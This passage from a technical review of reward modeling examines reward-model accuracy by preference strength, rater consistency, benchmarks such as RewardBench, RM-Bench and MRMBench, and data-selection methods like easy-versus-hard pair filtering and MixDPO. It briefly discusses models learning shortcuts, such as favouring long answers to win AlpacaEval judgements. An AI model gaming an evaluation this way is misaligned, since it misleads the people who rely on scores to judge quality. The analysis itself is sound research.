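| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

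Average accuracy depends heavily on how many pairs of each kind a test set contains. The safety model averages 64.5% on safety pairs, below the 72.9% unweighted mean of its four scores, because weak preferences outnumber strong ones. Weak preferences also became more common as Meta's chat model improved and raters more often had to choose between two good responses. Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, but it reports no experiment that tests this, and raters were seeing fewer such pairs over time.

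A reward model can easily predict a strong preference only if it has learned the relevant criterion. On helpfulness pairs where one response was significantly better, the safety model was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. Even on safety pairs, the safety model was good mainly at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. It was right 94.3% of the time when raters chose a safe response over an unsafe one, but only 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe.

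Meta also tested the loss that Verhoeven and colleagues later used, which sets a larger margin for stronger preferences. Meta tried two sizes of margin, and the larger raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs where one response was rated significantly better. Meta concludes that the larger margin hurts accuracy on similar responses, but the evidence is thin. On the weakest preferences, accuracy was 54.5% with no margin, 55.0% with the smaller margin and 54.3% with the larger one.

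### How consistently people judge the same pairs

Part of the decline comes from the raters. Meta notes that they agreed with one another more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, tested whether people make the same choice twice. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29 cases) when they had called it "slightly better".

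These numbers are small, and the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so chance could explain it. The scale also included "about the same", so a participant who moved from a slight preference to that answer presumably counted as inconsistent.

If test labels were no more consistent than this, the accuracy ceiling would be between 74% and 85% for strong preferences and between 59% and 71% for slight ones. Meta's helpfulness model scored within these ranges, at 80.7% and 60.9%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and raters, but it suggests that a better model might not score much higher on slight preferences.

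In response, the memory study tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test more reliable, but it no longer measures performance on weak preferences.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, filtered a training set in a similar way. Three to five raters compared each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings, and removed the pair if these differed by more than 2 or their average rounded to zero. Ratings that favour different responses can pass the first test only if they are −1 and 1, and then the average rounds to zero, so the ratings kept for each remaining pair all favour the same response. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but much of this increase follows directly from the filtering. The 7,118 remaining pairs included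 the 352 used for validation, so accuracy on those 352 could not show how a reward model handles pairs where raters disagree about which response is better.

The instructions to these raters also show why a slight preference differs from a subtle error. Raters could choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. If only one answer was correct, the right rating was "much better". Under these rules, raters would strongly prefer one of the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat, although the sentences differ in one word. When two responses seemed tied in every other respect, raters had to prefer the shorter one, so a model could predict some of these labels from length alone.

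Slight preferences may also depend on which response a rater reads first. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters favoured the second response in 56% of slight preferences but only 52% of stronger ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that raters may favour what they read last, or that stronger language models wrote more of the second responses. If stronger models were the cause, the imbalance should have been largest among strong preferences, so reading order seems the more likely explanation.

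Even a nearly even vote doesn't establish that two responses are close in quality. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level q:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q).

With a reward difference of 1.5, about 95% of raters prefer A when the noise level q is 0.5, but only 68% do when q is 2. An unclear prompt may be one reason for the higher q. Doubling both the reward difference and q leaves the probability of preferring A unchanged, so votes alone can't distinguish a small difference from a noisy prompt. Khorasani and colleagues estimate a relative noise level from rated preference strength and from models that had not trained on the prompt. They caution that their estimate may also reflect the difficulty of the task or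 the models' own errors.

### Benchmarks with a correct answer

To avoid inconsistent labels, benchmark designers often choose pairs in which one response is better by a fixed standard, such as following the instruction or being factually correct. RewardBench has an ordinary Chat category and a harder one called Chat-Hard. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and compared them with others in October 2024.

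| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Their reward model, standard Bradley–Terry loss | 97.5% | 80.3% |
| Their best reward model | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.1% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge | 97.2% | 70.2% |

These models have similar scores on Chat, but their Chat-Hard scores differ by up to 21 percentage points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe Chat as a choice between a bad and a good response, and Chat-Hard as one between a good and a great response. Their best model scored 95.0% on a Chat-Hard subset of natural instructions but 76.1% on a subset of manually written adversarial instructions, so attractive wrong answers seem to cause more trouble than small differences in quality.

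The source of the labels matters too. On the three subsets with human labels, the Skywork model was at most 2.2 points ahead of the paper's best model. On the three with GPT-4's labels, it was ahead by 10.8 to 19.2 points. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so the model may have learned to predict those judgements as well as to recognise better answers. Some subsets are also tiny. The scores of 76.1% and 78.3% on the manually written adversarial instructions differ by only one pair, since they match 35 and 36 correct answers out of 46.

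RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, tests subtle errors more directly. Style favours the correct answer in its easy comparisons, neither answer in its normal ones and the wrong answer in its hard ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports scores for the same initial model after Bradley–Terry training on different datasets.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.0% | 82.1% | 64.5% |
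| INF-ORM-Preference | 89.6% | 80.8% | 64.5% |
| Skywork-Preference | 86.5% | 78.7% | 63.3% |

The choice of dataset changed accuracy by 4.5 points on easy comparisons but by only 1.2 on hard ones. The first model scored 93.8% on safety and 63.7% on code. A program with a bug is wrong regardless of raters' preferences, so disagreement among raters can't explain the low score on code. The model must have missed the bugs or given too much weight to style. Even in 2026, the small reward models of Liu, Miao and colleagues were at best slightly more accurate than guessing on the hard comparisons.

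For MRMBench, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, freeze a reward model and train a small classifier on its internal representation of a single response. The classifier predicts a property of that response, so the reward model doesn't have to compare responses. The six properties are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with labels from PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer. The easy version has two classes for each property, such as correct and incorrect. The hard version adds a class in between, such as partially correct.

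The reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. Huo and colleagues conclude that subtle preferences are harder to capture. But adding a third class also makes it harder to guess correctly. The classes are unbalanced too, so a classifier can score well by always giving the most common answer.

The scores of another model, RM-Gemma-2B, suggest that this happened. It scored 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard one, which add up to 100%. On helpfulness it scored 71.7% in both versions, and the "helpful" class contains the same responses in both. Its classifiers would produce these numbers if they gave every response the same label. Yet its average on the easy version was 74.4%, only five points below that of GPM, a much stronger model. GPM scored far higher on harmlessness, at 90.9%, but its average over the other five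 properties was about a point lower than RM-Gemma-2B's.

The same reasoning applies to the results on correctness. The GPM model's accuracy fell from 72.6% on the easy version to 51.5% on the hard one, but the accuracy from always giving the most common answer would also fall, from about 74.5% to 47.3%. Compared with that baseline, the model did slightly better on the hard version, so its lower accuracy isn't evidence that it struggles with fine distinctions.

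### Larger models, more data and written reasoning

Size seems to help reward models most where a response has a definite fault. On the hard version of MRMBench, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B beat GPM-Gemma-2B, a smaller model from the same developers, by 13.7 points on harmlessness and 8.2 on correctness. It led by at most 3.5 points on helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and scored 1.9 points lower on coherence. The two started from different language models, so size may not be the only cause.

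A larger reward model can even do worse at predicting human choices that have no verified answer. On one subset of the human preferences in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched 57.5% of the choices, while a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters matched 62.9%. Meta found that larger versions of its Llama 2 reward models were more accurate and that accuracy was still rising with more data. But it reported these trends only for all pairs together and for pairs in which one response was significantly better, so they don't show how much size or data helps on weak preferences.

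The quality of the training data can matter more than the amount. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier results in which reward models built on Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard after training on HH-RLHF, and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, while HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Most HelpSteer2 responses received at least three ratings, and outliers were removed, which may explain part of the difference.

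Better data also helped on questions with correct answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training on its comparisons gave an RM-Bench accuracy more than five points higher than training on the best of the three older datasets. The improvement was similar on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer to a difficult question. A model whose training data included science and code had the best JudgeBench score, 73.7%.

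Writing out reasons before the verdict might also help, since a model that compares two responses step by step could notice an error it would miss when giving only a score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested this with justifications their raters had written. They trained one model to write a comparison and then name the better response, and another to name the better response directly.

| Training target | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | RewardBench overall |
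|---|---|---|---|
| Written comparison, then verdict | 82.2% | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| Verdict only | 80.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Score from their best Bradley–Terry model | 85.7% | 98.1% | 94.1% |

Adding written reasons raised the Chat-Hard score by 2.2 points, or about ten more pairs judged correctly, but lowered the score on mathematics and code by six points. Using up to three reasons per pair instead of one helped much more. With only one, the Chat-Hard score was 71.7%.

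The raters' justifications may have been too superficial to teach much. In an example from the guidelines, the justification for preferring one explanation of photosynthesis over another is that it has better style and formatting and gives additional facts. A model that imitates such comments learns how people describe a choice but gets little practice at checking facts. The experiment also used only about 6,600 training tasks, and it doesn't test newer reward models trained with reinforcement learning to produce reasoning that leads to correct verdicts.

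### Adding measurements to the text

Another way to help a reward model is to supply information it might not extract from the text. Oprea and Bâra tried this in April 2026 with ten language models on HH-RLHF. They first trained each model on the text alone, then added four measurements of each response: its length, its toxicity according to an automatic classifier, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. The best model used DeBERTa, which has about 435 million parameters.

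| Input to the best model | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

The other nine models improved by 7 to 9 points. Oprea and Bâra conclude that text alone misses part of what people value. Their paper's title mentions "shades of gray", but they don't report results separately for close pairs, so the entire gain could have come from clear pairs.

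The size of the gain is also surprising because chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF hardly differ on these measurements. Chosen responses are about three words longer on average, and both groups have refusal rates between 72% and 73%. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the measurements become useful in combination. This is possible, but it wouldn't explain why toxicity alone added six points.

An accuracy of 83% is hard to reconcile with earlier checks of Anthropic's labels, which found agreement of only 56% to 63%. For any model to reach 83%, two raters would have to agree on at least 72% of pairs. The original crowd workers may have been more consistent with one another, but the result needs replication, especially since Oprea and Bâra give no error bars.

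In one of Oprea and Bâra's examples, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The chosen response suggests tricking a gullible person out of a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog poop. Oprea and Bâra used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. The largest weight was 0.0035, for "gullible". In a clearer pair about heavy drinking, "calm" had a weight of 0.087, about 25 times as large. They infer that the model prefers indirect harm to open humiliation, but with weights this small, it may have had almost no basis for choosing.

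### Overlap with training data and hidden conflict pairs

A reward model can also score well because it was trained on similar data. Oprea and Bâra apparently used the later of the two DeBERTa models that Revel and colleagues studied, which its developers had already trained on HH-RLHF. This earlier training on the same dataset may partly explain why the model outperformed larger ones, including two with about 7 billion parameters.

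Huo and colleagues tried to limit this problem in MRMBench by drawing test examples from the validation sets of the original datasets, which developers usually leave out of training, and by excluding reward models known to have trained on similar data. This makes it less likely that a model has memorised the test examples, but a model could still have learned the habits of a particular group of raters through other data from the same source.

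Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict a reward model's usefulness. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each to train the same language model, and compared benchmark scores with the results. The correlation was 0.34 for RewardBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.89 for MRMBench. The ten reward models came from only two starting models and five amounts of training data, so the correlations could be quite different for a more varied group.

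None of these scores measures how a reward model handles trade-offs. MRMBench tests each property separately, so a model could represent correctness and harmlessness perfectly and still weight them wrongly. RewardBench and RM-Bench report averages by category and don't mark the pairs in which each response is better on a different criterion.

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines tell raters to settle such conflicts by favouring the criterion that is higher on a ranked list. Following instructions comes first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A reward model that predicts these choices well may have learned Nvidia's order of priorities, which need not match how users would weigh the same qualities. Raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For a better test, researchers could use these scores to find pairs in which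 one response is more correct and the other more coherent, and report accuracy on those pairs separately.

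## Whether to train on easy or hard pairs

A developer who can't improve the labels can still choose which pairs to train on. The mathematics of the loss supports choosing either clear pairs or close ones. Labels on clear pairs mostly push the model in the same direction, while a label on a close pair carries more information about the gap between its two responses. Researchers have tried both and reported better results from each than from training on every pair.

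Several studies favour easy pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues score every pair with one reward model and train a second on the pairs with the largest score gaps. *Less is More* (2025) applies the same idea to DPO, but calculates the gap from both external and implicit rewards so that errors in either have less effect. Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest validation loss. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues measure each gap with an oracle, a reward model they assume is correct. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), Xiao, Kim and colleagues sort prompts instead of pairs, and count a prompt as difficult if a model's own answers to it score low on average.

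Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the pairs but uses a different loss for those with similar ratings.

| Study | What counts as easy | Model trained | Share kept | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Large absolute gap under a first reward model | Reward models, 3 to 7 billion parameters, then language models trained on their scores | Easiest 40–60% | GPT-4 compares answers with the dataset's chosen responses | Wins 70–90%, against 64–80% with all pairs |
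| Lin and colleagues | Large absolute implicit reward gap | DPO, 7 billion | Easiest 60% | The same | Wins 74%, against 67% |
| Gao and colleagues | Low validation loss | DPO, 7 and 8 billion | Easiest 50% | AlpacaEval 2 | Wins 25–29%, against 13–16% |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Large gap under an oracle | Reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning | Easiest 20% | Comparison with full-data training | Often as good or better |
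| Xiao and colleagues | Prompts whose answers score well | DPO, 7 and 8 billion | Easiest 75% of prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Slightly better than all prompts |
| Qi and colleagues | Large signed implicit reward gap | Reward model, 2 billion | Hardest 10% | RewardBench | Better than all pairs on one of four datasets |
| Qi and colleagues | The same | DPO, 8 billion | Hardest 10% | AlpacaEval 2 | Better on seven of eight results |
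| Pang and colleagues | Large gap between ratings | DPO on the easiest 88%, imitation on the rest | 100% | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Wins 14%, against 9% with DPO alone |

### The error argument for large gaps

Lin and colleagues start from the fact that a single label treats the rater's choice as certain. Suppose a share p of raters would make the recorded choice, and let m be the predicted margin. If the loss counted both possible choices in proportion to how often raters make them, it would be

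−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

The ordinary loss is −log σ(m), and the difference between the two is (1 − p)m. Lin and colleagues square this error, average it over the dataset and write the result as

[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of m².

The first factor is small if agreement is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent gaps.

The formula is flawed because it treats the average of a product as the product of the averages. This holds only if the two quantities are uncorrelated, but training pushes m towards the log-odds of p. Once a model has reached the correct margins, the squared error is 0.008 for a pair with 55% agreement, peaks at 0.078 near 78%, and falls to 0.022 at 95%. By this measure, the 55% pair has a smaller error than the 95% pair, contrary to what Lin and colleagues conclude.

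A sounder version of the argument uses the gradient. A single label pulls the margin with weight 1 − q, while the full set of votes would pull it with weight p − q. The single label therefore overstates the pull by 1 − p, which is 0.45 for the close pair and 0.05 for the clear one. But this assumes that every recorded label matches the majority's choice. If the labels are random draws from the raters, the errors on close pairs go in both directions and the average pull is correct. Single labels on close pairs then add noise but no bias, and removing these pairs discards information as well as noise.

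The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs and had GPT-4 judge 512 of them twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, it agreed less than half the time.

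They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps and used each to train a language model. The best of these language models won 5 to 11 percentage points more often than those trained using all the pairs, and 6 to 9 points more often than those from the best random subsets. Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size from the test results, which exaggerates the advantage over the full dataset but not over the random subsets, whose size they picked the same way.

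Filtering left the reward models' accuracy on 1,000 test pairs about the same but raised their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the rater's choice. This measure rises when the margins of a mostly correct model grow. Suppose a model ranks 65% of pairs correctly and all its margins are 0.5 or −0.5. Its calibrated accuracy is 54%. If every margin is four times as large, the figure becomes 61%, although the rankings are unchanged.

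Larger margins may also account for some of the higher win rates, because scaling up all the scores in reinforcement learning has the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### What the smallest gaps add

Qi and colleagues also argue from the gradient. They expect a model to learn more from pairs with small positive gaps, because the factor 1 − q shrinks as the gap grows. But 1 − q depends on the margin in the model being trained, and they measure the gap with a different, finished model. A new reward model starts with margins near zero on almost every pair, so the factor is about 0.5 on those pairs, whatever their gaps in the finished model.

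They state that the hardest tenth of the data beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. Their tables show that it won 64% of comparisons, 11 of 20 for reward models and 7 of 8 for DPO. Four of the 20 reward-model comparisons are overall scores, where the hardest tenth won only on SHP, by half a percentage point, and lost on the other three datasets by between 0.4 and 2.2 points.

The reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher overall on the four datasets than those trained on a random tenth. Selecting hard pairs therefore helped when the amount of data was fixed, but the reward models usually did slightly better when trained on all the data.

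The amount of data mattered little on SHP. Training on a random 10% of the pairs gave an overall score of 68.8%, compared with 70.1% for the full dataset. The hardest 5% of pairs gave 62.8%, the hardest 10% gave 70.6%, and the hardest 15% gave 71.1%. Much of the apparent efficiency of training on hard pairs comes from SHP having many more pairs than this reward model needed.

### Why the results conflict

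Part of the conflict comes from how the methods define difficulty. A clear pair with a wrong label can have a gap of −5, for example. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed gap, so this pair is among the first they select as hard. Lin and colleagues ignore the sign, so it is among the first they keep as easy. Gao and colleagues would discard it, because a strongly negative margin means a high loss.

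Xiao and colleagues, who measure something different, sample five answers to each prompt and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Answers to a difficult prompt are poor on average, but the best may still be far better than the worst, so the prompt can produce a clear pair.

The two camps' results conflict most on Anthropic's data. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, their reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the hardest tenth of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and it scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for all the pairs.

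The choice of scorer may explain this. Lin and colleagues computed the gaps with a reward model that had trained on the same pairs and had probably memorised some of them. A pair with a gap near zero could then be an exception to the usual pattern, with a clearly negative margin that training had raised. A dataset full of such exceptions would teach the opposite pattern, which would explain why accuracy was worse than guessing. Qi and colleagues used a model that had learned its preferences separately, and they tested on different pairs.

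Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. Gao and colleagues found that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent it. They also tried a more careful correction, reversing only the labels that ArmoRM judged wrong. In DPO training on UltraFeedback, this raised a Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%, while keeping only the easiest half of the pairs raised it to 28.9%. For a Llama model, the correction raised the win rate from 15.5% to 15.9%, and keeping the easiest half raised it to 25.3%.

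Label errors still seem to play some part, because hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling mistakes, than in a smaller and cleaner dataset. But the result from Wibisono and colleagues suggests that errors in measuring the reward gaps are not the main cause, because easy pairs were better both when an oracle measured the gaps and when the reward estimates were noisy.

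The quality of the chosen response could also matter, since the best of five poor answers may not be worth learning from. Xiao and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 answers instead of 5 to each difficult prompt, and by taking the chosen answers from a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change improved the final model.

A model's ability affects how many hard pairs it can use. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, measured each model's win rate after different shares of the data, and fitted a parabola to the results. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and at 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

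These percentages are approximate because a parabola always has a single peak, even if the real curve does not. Training on a larger share of the data also takes more steps, so a larger model might simply tolerate longer training. But Gao and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from its own difficulty ranking than from the 3-billion-parameter model's, which supports the idea that pairs should be matched to the model being trained.

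Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect when comparing two models of the same size. They trained each on the hardest quarter of the prompts and on equally large samples of easier prompts. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had no earlier preference training, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 29.5% with the easier prompts and 24.2% with the hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, reached 34.8% with the easier prompts and 34.3% with the hard ones. What a model has already learned can therefore matter as much as its size. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs had the greatest advantage for smaller base models.

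Model size doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, however. Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both trained 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on UltraFeedback, but Gao's group saw gains from training on the easiest half of the pairs and Qi's group from training on the hardest tenth.

The benchmarks account for some of the difference. AlpacaEval 2 has a language model compare whole answers to 805 general instructions, and such judges tend to favour long answers. In the Tulu experiment, the models trained on easier prompts wrote answers about 40% longer than the model trained on hard prompts. They led by 13.3 points in the raw win rate but by only 5.3 points in the length-controlled win rate.

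The measured benefit of Gao and colleagues' filter also depends on the judge. They reported that it raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B model from 18.2% to 24.9%. When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rate still rose, from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer responses. If much of the gain comes from length, training on the easy pairs may have taught the model a shortcut that scores well on this test.

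### Whether filtering removes subtle distinctions

Keeping only pairs with a large reward gap can remove the pairs that teach a reward model to make trade-offs. Suppose a reward model gives helpfulness a weight of 1.5 and harmlessness a weight of 1. In 90% of its training pairs, one response is one unit better on both criteria, so the gap is 2.5. In the other 10%, one response is more helpful by one unit and the other is more harmless by one unit, so the gap is 0.5. Dropping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps removes every pair in which the two criteria conflict.

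In the pairs that remain, the more helpful response is always the more harmless one too. A new model that starts with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness will raise both weights by the same amount, so its margin will stay at zero on pairs where the two conflict. Overall ranking accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 points.

The main experiments in favour of easy pairs don't test for this. Lin and colleagues report accuracy on all test pairs together, along with win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, but no results for pairs where the two conflict. They do note that performance fell when they kept less than half of the data, and suggest that the reward model had learned a "relatively simplified preference". Gao and colleagues report that filtering improved the accuracy of the implicit reward on test pairs, but don't separate close pairs from clear ones.

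The filter may remove pairs that help models with mathematics. Gao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The Mistral model solved 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower with the filter. These drops fit their earlier finding that many correctly labelled mathematics tasks rank as hard.

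Some of the Mistral model's drop on GSM8K came from formatting. The benchmark requires answers in a fixed form, and the filtered model often gave correct answers in a conversational style. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. The extra tenth of the pairs probably didn't double the model's mathematical ability, so formatting may explain most of the drop.

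Qi and colleagues come closest to testing subtle judgement, because they report RewardBench scores by category. The table compares the Chat-Hard and reasoning scores of reward models trained on a random tenth of the pairs, the hardest tenth, and all of them.

| Training dataset | Chat-Hard, random tenth | Chat-Hard, hardest tenth | Chat-Hard, all pairs | Reasoning, random tenth | Reasoning, hardest tenth | Reasoning, all pairs |
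|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 51.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 64.3% | 77.9% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.8% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave higher Chat-Hard scores than training on a random tenth on all four datasets, and higher scores than training on the full data on three of them. A plausible reason is that many pairs with small or negative gaps have a chosen response that lacks the features the scorer rates highly. Training on these pairs would make the model rely less on shortcuts, which would raise its Chat-Hard score.

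The reasoning scores show no such benefit. The hardest tenth never beat the full dataset, and on RLHFlow, a mixture of 100,000 synthetic pairs, it scored almost six points lower than a random tenth. On Skywork, the hardest tenth lost 22 points and a random tenth lost 20, so most of the loss came from having less data. Pairs that are hard by this measure therefore seem to help a reward model resist attractive wrong answers, but not find the small bugs that decide many reasoning pairs.

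A better experiment would train the same reward model on easy, random and hard subsets of equal size, then measure accuracy on verified one-word errors and on conflict pairs. It would also need several random seeds, since many of the differences in these studies are only a few points.

### How margin terms, soft labels and training order change the gradient

Developers can adjust how strongly a pair affects training instead of just keeping or discarding it. One method is the margin term from Llama 2, which changes the loss to −log σ(m − c), where m is the difference between the two responses' rewards and c grows with preference strength. Another method is a soft label, which replaces the certain choice with a probability p and gives the loss that Lin and colleagues used as their ideal.

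The table shows the effect on a clear pair and a close pair. Both have a predicted margin of 1 in the direction most raters prefer, so q is 0.73. A positive number means the margin rises, and a negative number means it falls.

| Loss | Pull on the clear pair | Pull on the close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one label for the majority choice | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin term of 1 for the clear pair and 0 for the close pair | 0.50 | 0.27 |
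| Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.22 | −0.18 |

The margin term almost doubles the gradient from the clear pair and leaves the gradient from the close pair unchanged. Like filtering, it shifts training towards strong preferences, but less drastically. Meta's results are consistent with this, since the larger margin helped on the strongest preferences and made little difference on the weakest.

A soft label mainly affects the close pair. The standard loss would keep raising that pair's margin, but the soft label pulls it back towards 0.20, the correct value for 55% agreement. The model still learns from the pair which response is slightly better, with less pressure to memorise the pair.

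Soft labels need a separate probability for each pair, since using the same one for every pair helps little. Gao and colleagues tried label smoothing, which treated every recorded label as correct with probability 0.6. This gave clear and close pairs the same target margin of 0.41. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 12.5% to 12.7% for the Mistral model and fell from 15.5% to 14.8% for the Llama model.

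Using a separate probability for each pair has better support, because Zhu and colleagues reduced overfitting by using the reward model's own predictions as labels. But those predictions carry the model's biases. If it scores long answers too highly, its soft labels will make that bias look like a property of the data. Estimating each probability from a few raters' votes would avoid this bias but would be imprecise, because with three raters the agreement rate can only be 67% or 100%.

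Training order does not change the loss function, but it does change the state of the model when each pair arrives. Suppose the clear pairs in an easy-to-hard curriculum teach the model to prefer long answers, and a hard pair with a short chosen response arrives near the end with a margin of −2. Its factor 1 − q is 0.88, compared with 0.5 if it had come first, so the pair produces a stronger update.

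The learning rate can cancel this effect. Many developers lower it steadily to zero during training, so the first tenth of the pairs gets 95% of the initial rate on average, and the last tenth gets about 5%. The step on the hard pair is then proportional to 0.88 × 0.05, or 0.044, compared with about 0.48 for a pair in the first tenth. A curriculum with this schedule nearly leaves out the hard pairs, so a gain from it doesn't prove that the order itself helped.

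Evidence is mixed on whether to train on easy pairs before hard ones. Pang and colleagues got better results from easy-to-hard training than from random order. Xiao and colleagues found no improvement when they sorted prompts this way for the Tulu model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, sorted training did well until it reached the hard pairs, and training on only the easy pairs in random order did about as well. Neither mixing random pairs into each batch nor raising or lowering the learning rate prevented the later decline. In that study, leaving out the hard pairs mattered much more than the order of the others.

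### Using close pairs as examples to imitate

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are useful but that DPO uses them badly. DPO's loss falls when the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows, even if both responses become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response drops from −100 to −110 and that of the rejected one from −100 to −130. The gap has grown by 20, so the loss is lower, but the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response. This problem, called likelihood displacement, is more common when the two responses are similar.

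Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between the two responses' ratings and applies DPO to the clearer pairs first. For the last 7,387 pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the chosen response's tokens, so it always pushes their probability up.

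| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |

MixDPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 with both models but worse with the Llama model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding user requests. Its performance also depends heavily on the threshold. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that imitation replaced DPO on about 30,000 pairs, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

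To isolate the value of the close pairs, they ran the same DPO stage and then continued with DPO, stopped, or switched to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Switching to fine-tuning gave the best length-controlled win rate. The chosen responses in close pairs were therefore worth learning from, but the experiment is weak evidence about the value of the preferences, because supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected responses. A model can learn to write good answers from such pairs without learning what makes one slightly better than the other.

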